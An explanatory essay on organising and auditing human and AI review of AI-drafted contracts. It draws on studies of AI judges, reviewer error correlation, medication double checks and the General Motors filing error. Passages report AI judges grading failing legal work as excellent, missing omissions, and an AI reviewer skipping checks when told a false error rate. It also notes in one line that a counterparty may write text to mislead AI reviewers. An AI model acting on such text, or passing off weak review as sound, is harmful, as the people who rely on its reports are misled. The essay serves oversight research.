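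The strongest model listed, Claude Opus 5.5, covered 47.5% of the points, and the small open models covered between 17% and 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 also did the grading, so its score may be too high. But the commentary is a demanding standard, and although no lawyers took the test, many good ones would probably also fall well short of 100%.

The same model scored 0.978 for drafting whole contracts, about twice its review score, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The drafting score measures whether a contract includes terms the model was given in a list, while the review score measures whether the model thinks of the right points without a list. That difference probably explains much of the gap.

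A weak review can look competent. In one example, a trademark licence required the licensee to get consent before using the mark on similar goods. The small model made sensible comments about missing royalties, a vague scope and an unclear consent process, and proposed new wording. But it left out the most important point, which is that the consent rule exists because, under Japanese law, the owner can lose the trademark if a licensee misuses it. A client would have had no way to tell that this was missing.

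### Why AI judges overlook missing text

Fox and colleagues studied omissions in more depth, in clinical notes that software writes from recorded consultations. An AI judge checks the note against the transcript for errors, much as a contract reviewer checks a draft against the negotiating emails. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact the patient or doctor had stated, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In the other 202, it contained something false.

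Eight versions of the judge scored each flawed note and its correct twin. A judge's accuracy was the share of pairs in which it scored the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was false content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

Fox and colleagues then tried five kinds of remedy. They told the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy, asked for a score instead of a yes or no, combined eight answers, changed the wording of the instructions, and had software rewrite the instructions automatically. Most of these changes made the judge stricter or more lenient with every note, without helping it tell incomplete notes from complete ones. The most useful was a direct instruction to report omissions. It raised the share of incomplete notes that one judge flagged from 13% to 26%,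 but that judge also flagged 12% of the complete notes.

The researchers' explanation is that the open question "is anything missing?" gives the judge no particular text to examine.

Two methods worked better, and both break the open question into many small ones. In the first, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step grades how serious it would be to omit each one. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method uses one long prompt that tells a single model to make its own list and check the note against it. The table compares both methods with two of the ordinary judges.

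| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, eight answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score out of ten, eight answers combined | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, one verdict per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that makes and checks its own list | 36.9% | 6.2% |

When the judge received the list but still gave one overall score, it improved only slightly, by about a third of the total gain. Most of the gain came from making it give a separate verdict on each fact.

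These results probably understate what a stronger setup could do, because the ordinary judges had to answer without extended reasoning. With more time to reason, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also got better at spotting false content, so omissions remained its weak point. Judges from a second model family had the same weakness.

Fox works for Composo, which uses its own AI judge, so the company could benefit from a method that improves on ordinary judges. But the main finding is more credible because Composo's own judge was among those tested and scored 0.52 on omissions, barely better than guessing.

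### An AI judge that passed failing work

An AI judge can also be too generous with text that is complete but wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for membership of the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in an invented case. The official examining committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, all below the pass mark of 50.

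The researchers then gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis and had it grade the same texts. It awarded them 88, 90 and 85 points. The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most about the use of legal provisions. The committee gave all three texts zero for this, partly because they relied on irrelevant or non-existent articles, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 points out of 30. GPT-4o also put the worst text only five points behind the best, so its marks wouldn't have helped someone decide which draft to reject.

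The committee members admitted that some of the texts had at first convinced them too. They changed their minds after reading the reasoning closely, which GPT-4o apparently failed to do even with the right answer available.

Three texts about one case are a small sample, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A leading model from late 2026 would very likely be a stricter and better judge. Still, a legal team shouldn't treat a high mark from any AI judge as evidence of quality until it has compared that judge's marks with its own lawyers' marks on the same drafts.

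### Models are good at filling a gap that someone has marked

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, August 2026) seems at first to contradict the evidence on omissions. Arbel and Hoffman hid a term in real contracts and asked language models, lawyers and lay readers to work out what it had said. The models were right 88% of the time, lawyers 59% and lay readers 55%, compared with 25% for guessing.

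One of the contracts was between a talent agency and a rapper. The hidden sentence let the agency keep its commission even if the show didn't take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. Readers saw the rest of the contract, with the gap marked, and a story in which the rapper is injured shortly before the concert. They then decided whether he still owed the commission, choosing from four answers. The models did almost as well in a larger test of 119 recent contracts, with 87% of their answers correct.

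The two sets of results are compatible because the readers in this experiment already knew that a term was missing. They also knew where it belonged and which dispute it would settle, and they chose from four answers, one of which was correct. A contract reviewer has none of this help. If a draft's liability clause lacks an exception for data leaks, nothing in the text marks the omission.

Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, AbsenceBench, in which models compared an original document with a shortened copy and had to say what was missing. The models did much worse at this than at finding added text, even with both versions available. They recovered much of the lost performance when the researchers put a placeholder at each deletion. A contract reviewer can't do the same, because anyone who knew where to put the placeholder would already have found the omission.

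The models also relied heavily on what contracts usually provide. When Arbel and Hoffman showed them only a contract's title and the dispute, the models still chose the right answer 68% of the time. Their accuracy fell to about 60% when the hidden term departed from the usual rule. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which had an unusual term, such as one letting a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without asking.

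A model can therefore be very useful to a legal team once somebody has found a gap. If the liability cap is missing an exception, the model will probably propose something close to what most parties would have agreed to. But without the emails, it can't reliably supply a term specific to the deal, such as the four-hour restoration time.

### Give the checker a list

The most useful lesson from these studies is to tell an AI reviewer what must be present. The list has to come from somewhere other than the draft, since a list made from the draft will have the same omissions. For the hospital's software contract, part of the list and the reviewer's findings might look like this:

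| The contract must provide that | Source of the requirement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier restores the service within four hours | Negotiating emails | Present: "shall restore the Service within four hours" |
| The liability cap doesn't apply to leaks of patient data | Playbook | Absent |
| The software warns staff about allergies | Head of pharmacy's notes | Absent |
| The hospital may audit the supplier | GDPR, Article 28(3)(h) | Present: "the Customer may audit the Supplier's compliance" |

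A model can prepare much of this list from the emails, the playbook and the law. Narayanan and Singh's catalogue of typical defects is another good source. It lists termination clauses without a cure period (the time a party gets to fix a breach before the other can end the contract), insurance clauses without minimum cover and safety clauses without escalation procedures. But somebody still has to add any promises the supplier made only in conversation.

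The team should decide which items are critical before the AI reads the draft, and treat any missing critical item as a reason to stop. An average would hide the omission, as with the scores in the clause study. When Fox and colleagues averaged their verdicts, complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and incomplete ones 92.9%, too small a difference to be much use. When they flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 2.7 times as many incomplete notes using the same verdicts, with the same rate of false alarms.

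Lists work poorly when a term is missing from where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the document. In the clinical notes, the single-prompt method flagged only 4 of the 57 notes in which the deleted fact also appeared under another heading, and the separate-list method flagged none. Contracts also contain repetition. If the service description mentions "rapid restoration within four hours" as a product feature, but the clause requiring the supplier to achieve it is missing, an AI reviewer might find the phrase and mark the term as present. A more precise list item, such as "the supplier has a duty to restore the service within four hours, and the hospital has a remedy if it fails", should reduce this risk, although nobody seems to have tested that.

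### When AI review is worth using

The best argument for AI review is that repeating it costs almost nothing. GPT-5.5 reviewed each psychology paper for about 30 cents, and the single-prompt method cost about 5 cents per clinical note. Reviewing a long contract might cost more, but still far less than a few minutes of a lawyer's time. A model can read every line of the contract after each round of negotiation, when a human reviewer may look only at the marked changes. As Arbel and Hoffman point out, models don't get tired or bored. If the supplier's lawyers change a definition in the fifth redline, an AI reviewer can immediately check every clause that uses it.

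More expensive tools don't always find more errors. In Litvak's test, the commercial reviewer Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and found 57 errors, fewer than GPT-5.5. But of all the systems, it found the most errors that the best general model had missed, so it could be worth paying for in addition to a general model when checking a high-value contract.

The main argument against relying on AI review alone is that it misses errors. The best method in the clinical study caught 59% of the critical omissions. If contracts are similar, 41 of every 100 drafts that each lack one critical term would pass without a warning. The other side may also write text to mislead an AI reviewer. And a clean report can do harm if it leads a busy lawyer to skip a check that would have found the missing term.

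An AI reviewer with a checklist may be enough for most routine confidentiality letters. For the contract that governs a hospital's medication software, AI review is worth running on every version, but it should not replace the human reviewers.

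## How should several reviewers be organised?

In October 2008, the law firm Mayer Brown cancelled the wrong public filing for its client General Motors, which ended the most important part of the lenders' security for a loan of about $1.5 billion. People at four organisations had received the drafts for review, and none of them noticed the error. AI was not involved, but the case shows how a document can pass several reviewers without anyone checking the point that matters.

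### Four organisations and one wrong file number

A lender with a claim on a borrower's property files a public notice, called a financing statement. A termination statement cancels the notice, usually after the borrower has repaid. If the borrower goes bankrupt, a lender without a valid notice may have to share the borrower's assets with the unsecured creditors.

JPMorgan acted for two groups of lenders to General Motors. One provided about $300 million in 2001 through a lease, secured on twelve pieces of real estate. The other lent about $1.5 billion in 2006, and its security included the equipment and fixtures at 42 GM facilities.

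The Second Circuit, a US appeal court, describes who did what in *In re Motors Liquidation Co.* (2015). When General Motors was ready to repay the lease, a Mayer Brown partner gave the paperwork to an associate. The associate asked a paralegal, who knew neither the deal nor the purpose of the request, to search for filings against General Motors in Delaware. The search found two filings for the lease and the main filing for the $1.5 billion loan. The associate put all three on the closing checklist, and the firm drafted three termination statements.

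Mayer Brown sent the checklist and drafts to a managing director at JPMorgan who was supervising the repayment. The director, who had also signed the documents for the larger loan, raised no concern. JPMorgan's lawyer at Simpson Thacher & Bartlett replied "Nice job on the documents" and asked for one change, to how the papers described the bank. The lawyer later approved and signed an agreement that listed the three filings by number.

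The mistake was discovered only after General Motors went bankrupt in 2009. JPMorgan argued that nobody had meant to cancel the larger loan's filing, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that a termination statement is effective if the lender authorised it, even if the lender didn't understand its effect. The Second Circuit then found that JPMorgan had authorised this one. Another 27 filings still protected parts of the loan, but Ortiz, in *Second Circuit Holds Secured Creditor to Errant Termination Statement Filing*, expected the error to turn a portion of the claim, "perhaps a very sizable portion", into unsecured debt.

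The lenders also failed to recover their loss from Mayer Brown. According to ABA Journal's *Mayer Brown isn't liable for $1.5B error that erased security interest*, another appeal court held that preparing the first draft doesn't give a lawyer a duty to everyone else in the deal. A hospital that receives a supplier's draft is in the same position as the lenders and has to check the draft itself.

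The checklist and the termination statements came from the same search and agreed, so comparing them wouldn't have exposed the error. To find it, someone had to open the third filing and see which loan it belonged to.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 30% of the defects in a contract, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the defects. Out of every 100 defects, the first reviewer misses 30 and the second catches 21 of those.

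Reviewers often have correlated errors, meaning that they miss the same defects more often than chance would produce. If each has a miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

At r = 0 the misses overlap only by chance, and at r = 1 both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. If each reviewer misses 30% of defects, the formula gives the probability that both miss a defect as 0.09 + 0.21r.

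| Correlation r | Defects both miss | Extra defects the second reviewer catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0 |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, the second reviewer finds half as many extra defects as an independent one would, at the same cost. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for people reviewing contracts, but it is unlikely to be zero.

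Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose half the defects are easy, with a 5% miss rate, and half are hard, with a 55% miss rate. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, but two reviewers would both miss (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or about 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Three such reviewers would all miss about 8% of the defects, compared with 2.7% if all defects were equally hard to see. Nearly all the defects that all three missed would be hard ones, so it would be better to find a reviewer who sees those easily than to add another similar reviewer.

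### Why reviewers miss the same defects

Lawyers with the same training learn to worry about the same clauses. Two commercial lawyers will probably both look for a fraud exception in a liability cap, and may both accept a definition of "critical fault" that covers only software being unavailable. Similarly, a shared checklist makes each reviewer better at finding the listed defects, but they will all tend to overlook any that its author forgot.

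AI summaries could also lead several reviewers to miss the same problem. In a survey of software developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% had used AI to understand proposed code changes or to guide their review. If contract reviewers do the same, and all start from one summary that omits the supplier's right to suspend the service, several may skip that clause. Most of the developers who received AI comments on a change checked whether the comments were valid, but that check can't reveal problems the AI missed.

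Reviewers also rely on one another. The privacy officer may assume that the lawyer has read the definitions, while the lawyer assumes that the privacy officer would have objected to a bad one. This can cancel the benefit of a second reader. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 30% of defects, but two reviewers who rely on each other miss 50% each. If their misses have a correlation of only 0.2, both miss 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 30% of defects, so the organisation pays for two reviewers but catches no more defects than it would with one.

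### In turn or at the same time

Many organisations pass a draft from one reviewer to the next. This saves effort, because each reviewer gets a cleaner text and nobody reports the same defect twice. But a later reviewer who sees the earlier comments may focus on checking those comments and assume that earlier reviewers approved the unmarked clauses.

In an independent review, each person reads the same draft without seeing anyone else's findings. This takes more time, and somebody has to merge the results. For important clauses, a sensible compromise is to have each reviewer submit written findings before reading and responding to the others'. The organisation gets the separate readings, and reviewers can still learn from each other. For example, after a doctor objects to the definition of "critical fault", the lawyer may notice that another clause uses the same definition.

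The choice of reviewer can matter more than the number. Suppose a lawyer misses 80% of defects in clinical definitions and a pharmacist misses 10%. Even if their misses were independent, two lawyers together would miss 64%. Under the same assumption, adding a lawyer to the pharmacist's review would reduce the share missed only from 10% to 8%.

However, when a contract is divided by expertise, reviewers can miss conflicts between the parts, such as a duty to delete the hospital's data within 30 days and a duty to help move the same data for 90 days. One person therefore has to read the whole document for such conflicts, and every definition needs someone responsible for it.

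When reviewers disagree, a named person should settle the point, a step known as adjudication. European breast screening programmes often have two specialists read each mammogram, with a third reader or a discussion to settle differences. A majority vote would be a poor substitute in contract review because it would discard real defects that only one reviewer caught. If three independent reviewers each catch 70% of the defects, 97% are caught by at least one reviewer but only 78% by at least two, so voting would discard about a fifth of the real defects.

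The adjudicator should therefore examine every finding, including those raised by only one reviewer, and record the reason for each rejection. This limits false alarms without assuming that reviewers who didn't raise a finding disagree with it. Adjudication can't catch a defect that every reviewer missed, as in the General Motors case, where the lawyers and bankers had no disagreement to settle.

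### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have required double checks for decades, usually by having two nurses verify a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say that double checks led to fewer errors or less harm than single checks.

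A review of double-checking by nurses identified three good-quality studies. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, reports that none of the studies in the review showed a difference in harm to patients.

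*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is a reduction of more than a quarter, but only one error prevented for about every 1,160 medicines. The researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

The way nurses double-check may explain some of these results. In a "primed" double check, the nurse who prepared the medicine tells a colleague what to expect, for example by asking, "Can you confirm that this is five millilitres?" In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 medicines to children in hospital. Primed checks were very common, and errors were no less frequent or serious with them than with single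 checks.

Nurses also skip checks or do only part of them. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses performed the required double checks for between about half and nearly all doses, depending on the study. Reasons for missed checks included interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant completed one of the seven items in a double check.

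Few studies have tested independent double checks well, so this research doesn't show that they are useless. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using them, but judiciously. Second readers of AI-drafted contracts may also have more errors to find than nurses checking syringes, because defects are far more common in the contracts.

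Contract teams could easily avoid priming their reviewers. A lawyer who writes "I've fixed the liability clause, can you confirm?" encourages a colleague to agree. Asking "How much could we recover if the supplier leaked every patient record?" makes the colleague work out the answer from the contract, and a wrong or uncertain answer reveals a defect in the clause. A junior reviewer should also submit findings before seeing the senior partner's.

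### How much checking each clause gets

No organisation can afford to have two independent experts review every clause, so it is reasonable to assign them based on how much harm a defect could do and how new the wording is. Severity should reflect the worst plausible harm rather than the average, just as a clause's risk level should reflect its worst score. A clause counts as new if its wording differs from the playbook's or if the organisation hasn't used it for this kind of deal before.

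| Worst plausible harm from a defect | Approved wording, familiar kind of deal | Changed or new wording, or a new kind of deal |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience or a small cost | Software compares the text with the playbook | One reviewer |
| A large financial loss | One expert | Two independent reviewers with different expertise |
| Injury to patients, exposure of their records, or loss of a service they depend on | One expert, who tests the clause against a realistic event | Two independent reviewers with different expertise, a realistic event and adjudication |

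Software should compare the texts to detect changes in wording, because the drafting model's summary of its changes may be wrong. The comparison must also cover the definitions and cross-references a clause depends on, or it would miss the hospital's broken reference to clause 11.

Tiered review may let errors through in the lower tiers. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that checked every drug. But the units reported their own errors, the comparison didn't adjust for other differences, and units with no double checks weren't clearly worse than those that checked everything. Units that reported frequent errors may have been more likely to introduce selective checks, or better at recording mistakes. A contract team can guard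 against the risk by giving a few randomly chosen low-tier clauses a full review.

### When a check is worth its cost

Lijo gives a rule for deciding whether to check at all. In his test, an AI reviewer received a one-page brief with nine figures that it could look up in a company's accounts. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes. If a share q of the briefs contained an error, checking would save an average of 600q minutes per brief, so it was worthwhile when q was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

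The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, mostly followed this arithmetic. When its instructions gave a true error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always did. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although when Lijo limited it to a single lookup, that lookup caught about a third of the errors.

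He then told the reviewer that 3% of the briefs contained an error when the true share was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The false belief saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Warning the reviewer that the 3% was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified but still checked nothing.

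This test involved one AI model that was told its costs explicitly, so it is weak evidence about how people behave. It does show how much a reviewer's decisions can depend on the error rate they believe. A hospital that has measured a drafting tool's error rate only on confidentiality letters shouldn't use that rate to decide how carefully to read a clause about drug doses.

The rule also assumes that a full check catches every defect, as it did in Lijo's test. But human reviewers miss some, and a second reviewer helps only by catching defects the first one missed. The table below keeps the check at 27 minutes and shows the defect rate above which each check is worth its cost. For illustration, it assumes that the hospital values preventing a serious injury at £2 million and a reviewer's time at £100 an hour.

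| Expected cost of a missed defect | Perfect check | First reviewer, who misses 30% | Second reviewer, independent misses | Second reviewer, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 4.5% | 6.4% | 21% | 43% |
| 200 hours (a 1% chance of a £2 million injury) | 0.23% | 0.32% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 20,000 hours (a certain £2 million injury) | 0.002% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The best model in Narayanan and Singh's study produced serious defects in 12.8% of its clauses. At that rate, if a missed defect wastes only ten hours, one reviewer is worth having but a second isn't. If a defect has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a patient, a second reviewer is worth having even when the two tend to miss the same defects, and would still be worth having if drafts became six times as reliable.

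The £2 million figure is debatable, and many clinicians would object to pricing an injury at all. The ranking depends less on the exact figure. If the hospital used £500,000 instead, every threshold in the lower two rows would be four times as high, and a second reviewer of the patient safety clauses would still be worth the cost at a defect rate of 12.8%.

### What happened to code review when volumes rose

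The cost rule assumes that reviewers have time for every check worth doing. But if AI speeds up drafting and the number of reviewers doesn't keep pace, each reviewer has more to check, as has already happened in software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the number of proposed code changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many changes.

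The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half, so nearly all of the lost human reviews were ones with written comments.

A wider study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found a similar trend in open-source code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people.

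He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though they note that many defects never lead to a reversal. A legal team would have even less warning, because drafting errors can stay hidden for years, and one party can't simply reverse a signed contract. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human review. The tier table could do this for contracts.

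### Should organisations limit the flow instead?

Some critics think better-organised review is the wrong remedy. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that judging the content of AI output fails even when qualified people do it. In one American case, a lawyer filed citations to non-existent decisions without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. Handing the judgement to an AI doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to verify the AI.

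Naito also argues that if V documents arrive in a period and each takes L hours to review properly, reviewers need at least V × L hours. If AI makes that load grow by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the load must eventually exceed their capacity. Doubling the number of reviewers at the start delays this by only 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year and there is no further hiring.

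Naito proposes instead to limit what enters review without judging whether any of it is correct. An institution would score each document from things it can count, such as pages and references, and cap the hours its reviewers spend each week. A document with a high score, or from someone who had used up their allowance, would enter the queue only if the submitter accepted some burden. Naito's example is a wait in person at an office, which he uses to show that such a rule is possible, not to recommend it. In his simulations, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years, but in most runs this advantage disappears if people learn to evade the score within about six years.

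Naito's argument is strong for patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone may submit, and he limits it to such places. A hospital, by contrast, mostly controls how many contracts it drafts. Suppliers can flood it with long redlines, but it can refuse to negotiate from them. In his examples, as with the General Motors filing, the reviewers apparently just read the document when they needed to check it against its source. That is a narrower problem than a general failure of human judgement, since a clerk could have discovered the invented citations by looking each one up.

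Counting would also be a poor way to judge danger. The pump supplier's one-sentence promise to report safety defects "promptly" and a form that cancels the security for a $1.5 billion loan would both get the lowest possible score.

The cap on hours is still worth borrowing. Suppose a hospital's reviewers can spend 30 hours a week on contracts, and a major contract takes 12. They can finish two and a half a week. If managers send four, the queue grows by one and a half contracts a week, and after ten weeks a new contract waits six weeks. Managers will complain, but they can see the queue and decide whether to hire reviewers, use a standard contract or drop a project. Without the cap, the reviewers would probably read each contract faster, and nobody would see what they missed.

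### A plan for one hospital software contract

Before anyone reads the AI draft of the invented hospital's £400,000-a-year software contract, the lawyer and the head of pharmacy spend two hours listing what the supplier agreed to in emails, meetings and demonstrations. An AI reviewer then checks the draft against the list, and software marks every departure from the playbook. The human reviewers don't see the AI's findings until they have submitted their own, because an AI that misses an omission could lead them all to miss it too.

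The lawyer assigns the clauses to tiers and gives each important part to two people who know different things:

| Part of the contract | First reviewer | Independent second reviewer | Question both answer from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service description and "critical fault" | Head of pharmacy | Intensive care doctor | The screen shows ten times the right dose at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. When must the supplier fix it? |
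| Restoration, changes and suspension | Head of IT | Senior ward nurse | The hospital disputes an invoice. Can staff still see patients' allergies? |
| Patient data and the end of the contract | Privacy officer | Records manager | The contract ends on 31 March. Who holds the records on 1 May? |
| Liability cap, exceptions and "Fees" | Lawyer | Finance manager | A leak costs the hospital £3 million. How much does the supplier pay? |
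| Governing law, publicity and notices | Software comparison | None | None |

If two reviewers answer the same question differently, the clause is probably ambiguous, even if neither marked it as defective. The notices clause moves up to the top tier if it governs how warnings about dangerous faults must be given.

A second lawyer, who had no part in the drafting, reads the whole contract for conflicts and then acts as adjudicator. If the head of pharmacy objects that "critical fault" leaves out wrong doses, the adjudicator has to deal with the objection even if the doctor hasn't mentioned it. The adjudicator can't reject a point about patient safety unless a clinician agrees in writing. If the hospital can't spare everyone listed in the table, it should drop the second reviewer of the liability clauses before the second reviewer of the clinical ones.

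Suppose the eight reviewers need 20 hours between them, the second lawyer needs five, and preparing the list takes two people two hours each. That makes 29 hours, or £2,900 at £100 an hour, which is less than 1% of one year's fee. The missing exception for data leaks had an expected loss of £26,000, so the review would cover its cost if it made that one omission about 11 percentage points less likely, before counting any benefit to patients.

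When the supplier returns a redline, the hospital compares it with its own last version instead of trusting the supplier's marks. Each change goes back to both reviewers of that part. If the supplier narrows the definition of "critical fault" again, the head of IT also has to review the change, because the restoration clause uses the same definition.

Before the executive signs, someone outside the drafting team opens every schedule and external document the contract mentions and confirms that it is the right one. If the contract refers to "Schedule 4" for the format of exported records, that person checks that Schedule 4 is attached, describes this product and specifies a format the hospital can read.

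## How can an audit show whether review works?

An audit has to check separately whether reviewers followed the organisation's procedure and whether they found the defects. Good records can show whether they followed the procedure. To learn how many defects they missed, somebody has to look for defects again or plant some for reviewers to find.

A check can follow its procedure and still fail. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2026, when a volunteer was helping to tidy up a huge computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteer searched for uses of eight pieces of code and deleted them because they seemed unused. The search had missed one use because the name came after a dot. The deletion broke the build, and a correction three minutes later restored six of the eight pieces.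 An auditor who asked only whether the volunteer had searched would have found nothing wrong.

### What the audit trail must hold

The audit trail is the record of who or what wrote, changed, checked and approved each passage. For the invented hospital's software contract, it might look like this:

| Record | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, settings and date | The drafting model's full version name, run on 3 March | Whether earlier test results apply to this draft |
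| Instructions | "Draft for the customer. Use the hosting template." | Whether the request caused the error |
| Sources | Negotiating emails, price schedule, playbook | Whether reviewers could have known about the four-hour restoration time |
| Each change and its author | The supplier replaces "within 24 hours" with "without undue delay", and the lawyer accepts | Who introduced a defect and who let it through |
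| Each reviewer's findings before discussion | Head of pharmacy: "critical fault" leaves out wrong doses | Who found what without help |
| Reasons for overrides | The adjudicator rejects an objection because clause 9 covers it | Whether the rejection was sound |
| Time spent | 70 minutes on the second version | Whether the reviewer could have read the text |

A product name isn't enough to identify a model. When Litvak tested AI reviewers, several of the model names he used were labels that providers can switch to newer software without notice, so he published the date of each run. The two commercial review tools gave no version. The audit trail should also record the model's settings. Narayanan and Singh, for example, recorded the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the wording. The trail also has to include the draft itself, because running the model again may not reproduce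 it.

Reviewers' separate findings are easy to lose because most teams merge all comments into one document. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts needed for one useful estimate: defects that only the first inspector found, defects that only the second found, and defects that both found. Nobody can recover those counts from a merged list. If an AI reviewer is involved, the audit trail should also show that people recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, makes this a condition of effective oversight.

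The organisation should keep all these records for as long as anyone can sue over the contract, but it should bear in mind that they may become evidence. The US transport department's seven-day limit on keeping prompts would prevent most audits.

### What approval rates and reading times can show

Dalvin Chien, a partner at the Australian law firm Mills Oakley, says that lawyers tend to treat AI output as a finished draft (Doraisamy (2026), in *Lawyers must avoid the 'seduction of good legal writing' by AI*). An approval rate near 100% would not by itself confirm this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every draft if the drafts were excellent.

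To tell these apart, the auditor needs a separate estimate of how many clauses were defective before review. Suppose that estimate is 5% and the reviewers changed 1% of clauses. Even if every change fixed a real defect, the reviewers missed four out of five defective clauses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong.

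A high correction rate doesn't prove that review is good either. A lawyer could change "shall" to "must" in a third of the clauses and still overlook a problem with the liability cap. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors combine correction rates with a close reading of individual cases.

Trends in corrections can be misleading because, as Naito points out, an institution observes only the errors its reviewers catch. If 50 of every 1,000 clauses are defective and reviewers find 60% of them, the records show 30 corrections, and 20 defects get through. If the reviewers become overloaded and find only 30%, the records show 15 corrections, and 35 defects get through. A manager who sees only the corrections would conclude that the drafts had half as many defects as before. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent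 with this concern. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Very short reading times are more informative than long ones. A forty-page contract might contain 16,000 words, which would take over an hour to read at 250 words a minute. If the log shows that a reviewer opened the contract and approved it eight minutes later, they didn't read all of it in that time. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an instruction to check only the changes, or a printed copy that the reviewer read instead. A long time is much weaker evidence, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was at lunch.

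Averages can also hide clauses that nobody read. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed people were making the decisions but couldn't consistently show it. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every score, but studied the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a person made the final click.

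Contract software often colours clauses too, and reviewers are likely to neglect the green ones. An auditor should measure reading times and count changes separately for the clauses the software passed.

Some reviewers read carefully but can't change anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement, and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could alter outcomes. For a contract team, the auditor could check how many of the last ten serious objections led to a change in the text.

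### Re-read a random sample of approved clauses

The most direct way to find defects that review misses is to recheck some approved clauses. The auditor draws 300 at random and gives them to a lawyer who had no part in the review and can't see the earlier comments. Suppose this lawyer finds no defects.

If a share p of all approved clauses were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at p = 1% and smaller at higher rates. An auditor who finds no defects in 300 clauses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clauses in a clean sample.

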